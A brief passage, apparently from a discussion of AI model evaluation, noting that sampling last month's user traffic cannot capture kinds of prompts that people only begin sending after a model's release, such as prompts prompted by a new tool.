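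A larger sample of last month's traffic would probably include the missing kind of prompt. But if people start sending such prompts only after release, perhaps because the new model comes with a new tool, no sample of that traffic will contain them.
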